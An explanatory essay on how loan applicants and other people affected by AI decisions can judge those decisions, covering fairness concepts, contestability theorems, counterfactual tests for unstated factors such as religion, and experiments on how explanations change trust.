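# How people affected by AI outputs can assess them from their own perspective

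## Who is affected by an AI output, and what they can assess

An AI output is anything an AI system produces from its input, such as a credit score, a shortlist of job applicants, a fraud alert at a welfare office, or a chatbot's answer to a medical question. An affected person is anyone whose interests the output affects, whether or not they use the system. Developers commonly evaluate their systems by measuring accuracy on test data. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) called for evaluation that also considers fairness, transparency and the values of the communities a system affects. Affected people can do some of this evaluation themselves, and other people or other models can try to judge as they would. The value of such an assessment depends on what the person is judging and how much of the system's work they can see.

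### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank gives her application to a language model, a program that reads and writes text, and the model rejects it. The bank sends her a letter with only one reason, that her debt is too high for her income. This wording is ordinary. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal notices for lenders in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, and one checklist there includes the line "Excessive obligations in relation to income".

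The rest of the example goes somewhat beyond documented practice. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks in 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI (the family that includes language models) for this (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI's impact on banking* that most relied on models built from decision trees, and warned against generalising from so small a sample. The banks did sometimes automate small retail loans, and at some of them the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked.

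Newer reports cover lending to companies rather than consumers. At the Singaporean bank DBS, AI agents draft credit memos that bankers then refine, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. Deutsche Bank's technology chief says AI has cut some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, according to CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes fast-growing research on another arrangement, in which a conventional model scores the applicant and a language model only turns the result into prose. The example uses the simplest case, in which one model both makes the decision and writes the reason.

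### Three questions about the refusal

The applicant can ask whether the refusal is correct about her, whether it is acceptable by her own values, and whether debt was actually the reason for it.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares a lender's actual decision with two standards of correctness. Write y = 1 if the applicant would repay and y = 0 if she would not. Under the first standard, a bank that wants to lend only to people who repay would ideally approve her exactly when y = 1. Because the bank cannot observe y in advance, the second standard relies on her features x, such as income, debts and work history. The bank should approve her when p(x), the probability of repayment for people with those features, exceeds some threshold τ. But the bank does not know p(x) either. It has only a model's estimate, p̂,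 and a file, x̃, that may contain mistakes, so in practice it approves her when p̂(x̃) > τ.

Suppose a loan applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 900 on her debts, or 30% of her income. The bank's file still lists a car loan of 450 a month that she has already paid off, which raises the figure to 45%. The bank lends when its model estimates at least a 90% chance of repayment. Of people with her true income and debts, 93% repay, so by the bank's own rule she should get the loan. But the model uses the faulty file and estimates 85%, so the bank refuses her. The refusal is wrong given her correct data. It might still be right about her, since she could be among the 7% who would default, but nobody will find out once the bank has refused her.

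An applicant can have reason to object even to a correct refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a separate dispute, about the lender's norms rather than its beliefs. The applicant might hold that debts she took on to pay for her mother's care should not count against her. She might also think a threshold of 0.90 is too strict, because with a lower one the bank would carry more of the risk of error. More data about who repays would inform that argument but not settle it. She and the bank may also disagree about what would count as an answer. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that a decision maker and a decision subject may differ over which justifications are useful.

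Whether debt affected the decision depends on how the model reached it. A stated reason is faithful when it names the factors that influenced the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. If the model weighed both her debt and her postcode, a letter that mentions only debt is incomplete, and the postcode is an unstated factor (an "unverbalized bias" in the research literature). If debt made no difference, the letter is unsound, even if she is deeply in debt.

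One can test a stated reason by changing the fact it names. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models choose between candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had ruled out, then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. For the loan, the equivalent is to lower the debt figure in the file, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the model. The bank can do this, but the applicant can't because she has only the letter.

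A faithful reason may still be a poor guide to action. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States whose assets exceed the $100,000 limit and who also own a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies them. A language model told them about the assets, which was true and cited the right rule. If they reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the home. The case also complicates the rerun test, because lowering the assets alone would not change the result, so the assets would wrongly seem irrelevant to the refusal.

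A "yes" to one of the applicant's questions leaves the other two open. The refusal may be correct because she would have defaulted, even though the model based it on her postcode, which she thinks no lender should use. The stated reason may be faithful because the model did base the refusal on debt, but that debt may be the car loan she no longer has. Or she may find the refusal acceptable because she believes the letter and agrees that banks should not lend to people deep in debt, but she may not be deep in debt, or the model may not have used her debt at all.

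### Decision subjects, users and third parties

The applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom an AI system makes or supports a decision. A user works with the system directly. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with a prescription. The system's output is a recommendation of 30 mg of penicillin, but the doctor, who is the user, decides to prescribe 50 mg. That decision affects the patient and her caregivers. A patient who thinks the dose is wrong is judging the doctor's decision, and her complaint may not apply to the system's output. Similarly, if a bank employee reviews a model's proposal on a loan, the applicant's complaint may apply only to the employee's decision.

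One person can also hold several roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driver who plans a route on a phone, and who therefore operates the system, makes the decision and bears the consequences. Much the same is true of a person who asks a chatbot for advice about her own life. In the paper's loan scenario, by contrast, customer-facing staff run the system, senior staff set the business rules, the applicant is the decision subject, and earlier applicants supplied the data the model learned from.

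Third parties are affected people who neither use the system nor are the subject of its decision, such as the applicant's husband or the seller of the house she hoped to buy. Many are harder to identify. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) discusses people with an indirect relation to AI systems, including Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat to their jobs and people whose online posts became training data. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) counts third parties, along with operators and decision subjects, among those who may challenge an algorithmic decision.

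These people have access to different information. The applicant normally sees the output and a stated reason, but seldom a reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its answer. She almost never sees what happened to other applicants, while bank staff can see results for many of them. A chatbot user sees the whole answer, sometimes with a trace or a summary of one, and can rephrase the question, but cannot see other users' conversations. A third party may see nothing and hear about the refusal at home.

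Some of this is deliberate. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an interview study built around a loan application, acknowledges that the interests of bank and customer may conflict. The study assumes that the bank's explanations are true to its model, but a real applicant can't be sure they are.

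### Explanation, justification and validity

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on algorithmic decisions. When a lender tells an applicant "Your debt is too high for your income", the sentence can be read as both. The lender is claiming that debt affected the model's output and implying that debt is a good reason to refuse someone. Under the CFPB's guidance, lenders mainly have to give the explanation. The reasons they give must be factors they actually used, so ticking the closest item on the form is not enough. But they need not describe how or why a factor counted, so they may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

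In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" more narrowly, to mean the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it might be used to judge. On their account, this defence rests on the model's track record and the legitimacy of its use. Checking a track record takes statistical and technical expertise, so ordinary decision subjects cannot reasonably do it. Experts must do it instead, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have. Other philosophers hold that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. In ordinary use, the word covers both.

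Huang and Grote also distinguish between two things a refused applicant may want. She may want recourse, which means getting a better decision in the future, for example by paying down her debt and applying again. Or she may want to contest the decision already made and have it reviewed or reversed, for instance because the car loan should never have been in the file. To contest it, she has to find the error herself.

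Validity is the extent to which an assessment measures what people take it to measure. Huang and Grote describe how models can lack validity, as when developers have used health costs to stand in for health needs, although the two can differ. Assessments of models can lack it too. If a bank asked applicants to score the fairness of its procedure from 1 to 5, the scores might reflect little more than who got a loan, a tendency called outcome favourability. Technical tests have the same problem. Rastogi's experiment depends on a text-matching rule to identify which candidate the model chose, and an early version sometimes returned the one the model had rejected.

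### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

The applicant is likely to call the refusal "unfair" first, and the word can mean several things. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) sets out the distinctions that social scientists use. Outcome fairness, or distributive justice, concerns who gets what, and whether the allocation fits a norm such as equality or need. Procedural fairness concerns whether the decision process was transparent, consistent and impartial. The paper adds interactional fairness, which covers respectful treatment and adequate explanation. Another tradition derives the fairness of the outcome from that of the procedure. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the philosopher John Rawls, whose "pure procedural justice" counts a result as just if a just process led to it, even where nobody could say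 independently what the result should be.

Computer scientists mostly measure outcomes, and measure them over groups. A common criterion is demographic parity, which for loans means equal approval rates. Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply, and the bank approves six from A and three from B. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

The applicant belongs to group B, and she knows one of these twenty results. Her own refusal tells her that the bank turned down at least one person from her group. That is true if it approved three of the ten, and equally true if it approved six, in which case the rates match and the gap is zero. A rate needs a count of approvals and a count of applicants, the measure needs two such rates, and she has none of the four numbers. (How much a person can infer from a single case is a larger subject, and theorists have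 worked on it directly.)

With all twenty results she could compute the gap, but she would still know little about the procedure. A bank that approved six people from each group by lot would satisfy demographic parity, but few applicants would call that a proper way to assess credit. A bank that applied the same debt limit to everybody could produce the 30-point gap if people in group B carried more debt. Whether that gap is itself unjust depends on one's norm for outcomes and on why group B owes more.

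### Methods of assessment and the studies that test them

Theorists ask what an affected person could in principle establish from what she sees. The other kinds of study each test a method of assessment empirically.

A person can read the stated reason for a decision and judge the decision by it. Experimenters study this by varying the explanation and observing how people's judgements change. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), for example, presented information as text, as dialogue and in interactive form. To test whether the stated reason is faithful to how the model reached its decision, researchers change one input, rerun the model and compare the results, which is called a counterfactual test. People can also rate outputs for qualities such as fairness or helpfulness, and researchers study how far raters agree and what their scores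 reflect. When nobody asks the affected group, other people or language models can estimate its view, which psychologists call perspective-taking. Researchers check these estimates against what members of the group say.

Affected people can set the criteria for evaluating an AI system, choose the test cases or run the tests. Case studies of these evaluations record what participants chose and found. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), for example, participants discussed which indicators would help them judge fairness on the lending platform Kiva. Affected people can also pool reports of what happened to them, which may reveal patterns that no single case shows. Researchers study the resulting databases and complaint files. Affected people can also contest individual decisions. Researchers assess this method from the records of systems in use,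 counting who appeals, how often a reviewer reverses the decision and on what grounds.

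## What theory says an affected person can judge and infer

A refused loan applicant can judge whether the refusal is acceptable and form a view of how the model reached it. Philosophers have given several arguments for taking such judgements seriously, but these support her judgement of what is acceptable much better than her beliefs about how the model works.

### Why the judgement of affected people counts

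One argument is that a decision must be justifiable to each person who bears its consequences. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon developed this idea by arguing that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares objections person by person, so small gains for many people do not automatically outweigh a heavy burden on one. Huang and Grote quote Reuben Binns's related view that institutions should not rely on controversial propositions "which citizens might reasonably reject".

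Even if she wants the loan, the applicant has to judge whether her objection is reasonable by weighing it against the objections that others, such as savers whose money the bank might lose, would have to a laxer rule. The refusal may also be unacceptable even if she says nothing. *Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) describes how people adjust their wants to what they can get, and someone who expects refusals may stop objecting to them. Scanlon's test allows for this, because it concerns what an informed person could reasonably reject, whether or not she actually does. A philosopher could therefore apply the test without asking her, but the best reason to ask is that she knows what she loses by being refused, and the philosopher may not.

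Democratic theorists argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Their views can be self-interested, since the point of having a say is to protect one's interests. But approved applicants and savers have interests too, so judging a lending rule only by the views of refused applicants would be one-sided. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken strictly, gives almost everybody a say. Adapted expectations are a bigger problem here than for Scanlon's test, because a person who has learned to expect little may support a rule that harms her. Some people also can't object because they never learn that a system affected them, for example when an automated filter keeps them from seeing a loan offer.

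Standpoint theory holds that people in a subordinate position can notice things that those in charge overlook. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding argued for this view in the 1980s. The applicant knows that she spent a two-year gap in her work history caring for her mother, while bank staff may see only a gap. Her interest in the outcome gives her a motive to look closely but also to slant the facts, so the bank can fairly ask for evidence. A person who has come to regard refusals as normal may notice nothing. Standpoint theorists reply that a social position does not bring insight automatically, and that people gain it by comparing their experiences and reflecting on them together. Even then, they learn mostly how institutions treat them, and they do not learn what weights a model uses.

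So the applicant has some authority over whether the bank may count the debts she took on for her mother's care. Her view helps settle whether the rule is justifiable to her, though other people's views matter too. She has no such authority over how the model works, and she can be mistaken about it. Many complaints combine a moral claim with a factual one, as when she says that the bank turned her down for her religion and that this is wrong. The bank cannot answer her moral objection with accuracy figures. To prove that religion played a part, though, she needs more evidence than her own rejection.

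Even an affected person's knowledge of her own life has limits as evidence. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but may not know which of them matter to the headache.

### Justifications for decision subjects

If affected people have authority mainly over what is acceptable, they need information that helps them judge it. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that research on explainable AI has concentrated on how a model turns inputs into outputs, but that decision subjects also need to know which norms and values guided the system's use. They call an account of these norms and values a justification. The term does not cover text that a program generates to rationalise a single output.

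They reason that people tend to treat an automated system as if it had purposes, or as a puppet of the institution behind it, and therefore ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who points out that people want to know whether a human official can defend a choice and seldom care about the exact mental process behind it. Vredenburgh also defends a right to explanations in an influential paper that Huang and Grote discuss, arguing that people need explanations to advocate for themselves. Kolářová and Schmude add that an institution can fully explain why it decided to use a model and what criteria it set, even when nobody can trace the model's calculations.

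They propose four design principles for justifications. A justification should be normative, describing values and intentions rather than technical features. It should be argumentative, presenting the different parties' points of view. It should be challengeable, so that readers feel invited to disagree. And it should be relational, or adapted to the relationship between the institution and the reader.

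Kolářová and Schmude's example is a system that the Austrian employment agency AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors would have used the ratings to help decide what support to offer. The project stopped in 2020, before deployment. Kolářová and Schmude drafted two information sheets for the people it would have rated. One gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm them. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided development. A jobseeker could use these sheets to decide whether the system was acceptable and whether to speak to a supervisor. She could not learn from the list whether the agency had kept to its principles, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest a further sheet for that.

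Their position paper did not test the sheets on jobseekers, but it cites a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, who worked with people from the local community to design an algorithm for distributing food donations. Participants chose how much weight to give values such as income and travel time, and became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. That is evidence that people accept a system more readily when they know its values and helped to choose them, but not that the individual decisions were right.

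### Good justifications for decisions made on other grounds

The obvious reply to Kolářová and Schmude is that an institution can give a good justification for a decision it made on other grounds. The usual definitions of justification allow this. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey's definition, under which a justification explains why a decision is good, but "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made".

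Suppose a model refuses the loan because of the applicant's religion. A bank officer then reads her file, sees that her debts exceed the bank's limit, and writes a careful defence of the refusal. The limit is reasonable because it protects borrowers as well as the bank. The officer has shown that a refusal could be justified, but not that the model refused her because of her debts, or that it would have refused somebody of another religion with the same debts.

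Kolářová and Schmude concede that a justification without an explanation behind it can satisfy readers even when the system discriminates, and they conclude that people need both. They would also let people subject to a decision trigger a review when the outcome seems to conflict with the institution's stated values. For instance, if an organisation claims that its algorithm ignores race, someone who suspects otherwise should be able to have the claim checked.

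A justification that meets a demanding standard already includes some explanation of how the decision was made. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should require justification. The justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and connect them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisory body can examine. The paper also cites European data protection guidelines, which call for the institution to state the categories of data used, why those data are pertinent, how it built any profile, why the profile is relevant, and how it used the profile in the decision about this person. The reasons for using the data are justification in the ordinary sense, but statements about how the institution built and used the profile describe the process, and their truth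 does not depend on how good those reasons are.

### Four levels of contestability

Suppose the bank does explain how its model behaves. Freiesleben and colleagues ask how far this would help the applicant show that the refusal was wrong, judged by the bank's own rules. As before, y records whether she would repay, p(x) is the true probability of repayment, p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the bank's file on her. d(x) is the decision the bank's threshold rule would give if it knew p(x), and d̂ is the decision the bank actually makes, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A file z is "nearby" if its distance from x̃ is less than a small number ε.

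| Level | What is wrong | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | d̂(x̃) ≠ y |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true features warrant | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about some nearby file | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some nearby z |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some nearby file | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some nearby z |

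If the bank's file is accurate, then among the lower three levels, each implies the one below it. A wrong decision about her is also a wrong decision about a nearby file, because her file is at distance zero, and a wrong decision requires a wrong probability. The reverse implications do not hold. The bottom level is very weak, since almost any model gets some probability slightly wrong.

An explanation shows only how the model behaves, so to find an error, the applicant also needs some idea of how it should behave. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three common intuitions about this and pair each with a kind of explanation that could conflict with it. They prove that such conflicts reach only the bottom two levels, even when the intuition is correct.

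One intuition is continuity, the idea that very similar people should get the same decision. It can conflict with a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as "with 5,000 less debt you would have been approved". If the change is tiny, the applicant may feel that the cutoff is arbitrary. Their Theorem 1 shows that one of the two decisions is contestable if continuity applies to her file and the altered file, and the two are less than ε apart. The correct decision is then the same for both files, but the model gives different decisions, so it must be wrong about one of them.

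But the model may be wrong about the other file. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case with a single feature x between 0 and 1, where the true probability is p(x) = x and the approval threshold is 0.5. Their model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. It refuses an applicant at x = 0.20 because its estimate is 0.40. At x = 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52, and she would be approved. Both true probabilities are below 0.5, so the model correctly refuses her but wrongly approves applicants at 0.26.

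Another intuition is monotonicity, such as the belief that a higher income should never reduce a person's chances. It can conflict with LIME, a method that fits a linear formula g, with a weight w for each feature, to the model's estimates at randomly sampled points near the file. Suppose that the true probability rises with feature k but LIME gives this feature a negative weight wₖ. Theorem 2 states that the model is somewhere inaccurate if

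E[(g(z) − p̂(z))²] < Var(wₖzₖ),

where z is a random nearby point with independently sampled features. The left side is LIME's average squared error, and the right side is the variation that feature k contributes to the formula. Without this condition, the negative weight might merely reflect a poor fit. In the artificial case, the model's estimates fall as x rises above 0.5, although the true probability keeps rising. At x = 0.60 it estimates 0.80 when the truth is 0.60. Both exceed 0.5, so the error makes no difference to the decision.

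They also found a conflict of this kind in a model they trained on the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 borrowers. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The researchers had deliberately let the model overfit, and it was right only 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the borrowers in the data are good risks. The example shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how common they are in the models banks use.

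The third intuition is that certain facts are enough to settle a case, as good savings might be for approval. This intuition can conflict with an anchor, which is a set of conditions B under which the model almost always gives the same decision to nearby files. Suppose the model refuses a share 1 − δ of the nearby files that satisfy B, and that everybody who satisfies conditions A ought to be approved. The decision is then contestable somewhere if P(A and B) > δ (Theorem 3), because the overlap is too large to consist only of the anchor's exceptions and the model must be refusing somebody it should approve. Again, that person need not be the applicant.

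The intuitions may also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can have almost identical records, yet the law lets only the 18-year-old sign for a loan. Very high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment, which can make repayment less likely.

### Evidence that could overturn the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can reach the higher levels. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that perform about equally well overall disagree about the same person. When a bank trains a model, it makes some choices for good reasons and others arbitrarily, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the random steps in training), and different choices can produce such models. They call a random sample of these models, all from the same selection process, a Rashomon set.

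Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. If approval is the correct decision, 70% of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30% are wrong. Either way, at least 30% are. This is the idea behind Theorem 4, which assumes that her file has no errors:

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}.

The probabilities describe which model the bank ends up with, so they don't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. It came from one of the 70 models that refuse her, and if refusing is correct under the bank's rule, all 70 are right about her. She can argue that another random seed might have got her the loan, and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the seed it used. The bank could reply that most of the models refuse her. This seems to me a good case for having a person review her file, and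 a weaker one for reversing the decision.

Agreement among the models would not show that the bank was right either. If all 100 reject her application, the lower bound is zero, but they could all be making the same mistake. Estimates from small samples of models also tend to understate the bound. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to draw the sample at random, without regard to the applicant's file, so that neither side can pick models that favor it. Their theorem also assumes that the selection process is known. A bank that bought a language model from another company would first have to decide which alternatives count as equally well supported.

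Errors in the file are a simpler basis for contesting the decision. Under Theorem 5, the refusal is epistemically contestable if the bank's model decides correctly whenever it has correct data and the applicant proves that her true features would have changed its decision. The repaid car loan in the earlier example is such a case. The first condition assumes a lot about the model, but a bank that denied it would cast doubt on its own system. To use this argument, the applicant has to see her file and be able to run the model on corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

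The remaining kind is overruling evidence, facts that the model never considered and that would change the decision. For example, a student whose essay a detector flags as cheating might produce her early drafts. Theorem 6 is meant to show why such facts should count. It states that a decision maker who knows the true probabilities will not, on average, make more wrong decisions after considering extra evidence.

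More evidence means fewer wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it can mean more at other thresholds. Suppose 200 applicants look identical on paper, each with a 92% chance of repaying, and the bank's threshold is 90%. It approves them all, and 16 default. Now suppose extra evidence splits them into 100 people with a 99% chance and 100 with an 85% chance. The bank approves only the safer group, of whom one defaults, and rejects 85 people who would have repaid. Its wrong decisions rise from 16 to 86. The bank still gains by its own standards, because a 90% threshold implies that a default is nine times as bad as rejecting someone who would have repaid. On that scale, its losses fall from 144 to 94. An applicant whose extra evidence lifts her above the threshold still has a good argument under the bank's rule, but she can't rely on the general claim that more evidence means fewer wrong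 decisions.

### What a counterfactual explanation lets a person contest

Counterfactual explanations are more useful for contesting discrimination than for proving that a decision was inaccurate. An applicant who alleges discrimination needs to show that an attribute the bank may not use affected the decision, not that approval was the correct decision. Huang and Grote argue that she can do this with a counterfactual in which only that attribute changes. They also consider a decision contestable if the evidence is strong enough to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision, which is a lower bar than Freiesleben and colleagues set.

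Counterfactuals for recourse concern things a person can change, such as her debt, but a person who suspects discrimination needs counterfactuals about her race, sex or religion, which she cannot easily change or should not have to. Both kinds can be true of the same decision. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, the smallest change that would have got Kenji hired is one more year of experience, but the model would also have hired him if he were white. They hold that he may rely on the counterfactual about race even though the other change is smaller.

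Showing that a different output would have changed the decision is not always enough. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. If a better score would have got him an interview, the test affected the outcome. He would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and had no bearing on the work. Reports from his previous jobs could help him show this, but another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

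It can also be hard to know which counterfactual to ask for. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Changing one attribute at a time would miss this. With two binary attributes there are three possible changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find errors in the data. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with debt payments below 40% of her income, and she knows hers are 30%, she will realise that something is wrong with her file. If it tells her that two more years in her job would have been enough, she will learn nothing about the error. Huang and Grote propose that the bank show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

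For other cases, Huang and Grote suggest letting decision subjects choose their own counterfactuals and query the model several times. Queries would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. They also suggest that case workers help people decide what to ask. This would cost money, and they leave open how much is reasonable.

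### Explanations chosen by an interested party

When the bank chooses the explanation, it can choose one that gives the applicant nothing to contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish this situation from a cooperative one, such as developers debugging their own model, who want explanations that reveal its faults. A bank that has refused a customer benefits from explanations she cannot use against it. They usually have this exchange only once, so the bank also has less reason to protect a reputation for honesty with her.

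Without lying, a bank could pick whichever explanation method gave the result that suited it. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person, using income data with 12 input features, and the methods disagreed. SHAP, which compares a person with a reference population, gave the first feature a large influence, while a method based on DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, ranked the ninth feature highest. Each method measures something real but different, and Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" against which to check them. A bank could also adjust a method's settings, the reference population, or the exact shape of the model itself.

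This makes it hard to say what the "main" reason for a decision is, but some questions about a model have more definite answers. How much religion contributed to the applicant's rejection may depend on the method used to measure it, but somebody can run the model to find out whether it would have approved the same file with a different religion in it. Huang and Grote make a related point about a proposal to require the explanation that best shows why a decision was made. They argue that a person should be able to contest a rejection if a change of race alone would have reversed it, even if race was not the primary reason. Bordt and colleagues likewise conclude that testing a model's decisions directly is usually better than testing its explanations.

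Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume a more cooperative bank, which wants to lend to everyone who will repay and will listen to evidence that it has misjudged someone. They acknowledge that many real disputes are different, and that it is unclear who should supply the evidence in those cases.

### Two models, one refusal

Suppose the applicant's file is accurate this time. She earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 of it, or 45%, on her debts. Her application also mentions that she keeps the accounts for her mosque. The bank uses one of two models. The debt-only model refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The religion-sensitive model applies the 40% limit to people whose files mention a mosque and a 50% limit to everyone else.

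Whichever model the bank uses, it refuses her and writes that her debt is too high for her income and that she would have been approved with 5,000 less debt. This explanation is true of both models, because paying off 5,000 would cut her monthly payments to 1,170, or 39% of her income.

| Debt payments | Organisation in the file | Debt-only model | Religion-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Mosque | Refuses | Refuses |
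| 39% | Mosque | Approves | Approves |
| 45% | Sports club | Refuses | Approves |
| 55% | Sports club | Refuses | Refuses |

The applicant sees only the letter, and it gives her no evidence about which model the bank used. In terms of probability, her odds on the religion-sensitive model after reading the letter equal her odds beforehand, multiplied by

P(refusal and letter | religion-sensitive) / P(refusal and letter | debt-only) = 1/1.

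If she thought beforehand that there was a one-in-five chance of the religion-sensitive model, she should still think so. Neither a better-written letter nor a sound argument for having a debt limit would give her reason to change that estimate.

Some of the stronger evidence also fails to distinguish the two models. Lowering the debt figure and rerunning the model confirms that debt matters with either one. Predictive multiplicity does not help, because both models refuse her. If the 45% had been an error, as in the earlier example, correcting it to 30% would get her the loan under either model, and the bank could go on applying a lower limit to other Muslims.

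A tester can tell the two models apart by changing "mosque" to "sports club" and leaving the rest of the file alone, including her work as a bookkeeper. The debt-only model still refuses, while the religion-sensitive model approves. This is a counterfactual test for an unstated factor. Because a language model can give different answers to the same file, the tester would need to run each version many times and compare how often the model approves each one.

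The result also depends on which file the tester uses. At 55% both models refuse whichever organisation the file mentions, and at 39% both approve, so a tester who tried only those figures would wrongly conclude that religion made no difference. A model might also ignore the word "mosque" but treat people from a mostly Muslim postcode more harshly. The tester would have to vary the postcode as well to detect this.

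Without access to the model, the applicant could compare their result with other people's. If the bank approved several non-Muslims with debt payments between 40% and 50% of income and refused several Muslims in the same range, that would be evidence for the religion-sensitive model. It would be weaker evidence than a rerun, since the applicants might differ in other ways. A lower approval rate for Muslims overall would be weaker still, because their debts might be higher on average.

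A rerun also requires the bank to have kept the file as it stood on the day, the version of the model and its settings. *Record Sufficiency* makes the general point that people cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. If the bank has since replaced the model and kept no copy, the applicant may be unable to find out which model was used to refuse her.

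## Experiments on how explanations change affected people's judgements

An applicant who receives a refusal letter will form an opinion of the decision even if the letter says almost nothing about the model behind it. Experimenters study such opinions by giving people a decision, or asking them to imagine one, and varying the explanation that comes with it. They then ask people how fair the decision was, how much they trust it, or whether they would appeal. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which dealt with lending, describes the aim of explanations as enabling people to "appropriately assess the quality and origins" of decisions. An experiment can test whether explanations do this only if the experimenter varies the quality of the decisions separately from the explanations.

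### An unfavourable court ruling

Researchers at UCD Smurfit School and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked (a process explanation), others read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation. According to UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, both explanations raised trust and made people less inclined to appeal. These are the averages on seven-point scales:

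| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Cognitive trust rose by 1.40 points, a large change for a short text to produce, but it started from a low level. If the scales run from 1 to 7, the rise would be almost a quarter of the range, and cognitive trust would have ended just above the midpoint of 4, with affective trust still below it. People who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing. The release gives no standard deviations, so one cannot calculate standardised effect sizes to compare with other experiments.

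The two explanations had almost the same effect on appeals, differing by only 0.13 points. This is odd if people were using the explanations to check the ruling, because an account of how the AI works in general can help people judge whether courts should use it, but does little to help them judge whether it got their own case right.

The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair. Respect was the strongest factor and accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The researchers varied the explanations but measured respect without varying it, so part of that figure may come from something else related to both respect and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations both help people understand how the AI works and signal that the court respects their need to understand.

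The release does not mention whether the imagined ruling was right, and it describes no comparison between good and bad rulings. As described, the experiment varied the explanation but not the quality of the decision. It is good evidence that an explanation makes people more accepting of a ruling against them, but it cannot show whether they should be more accepting of it.

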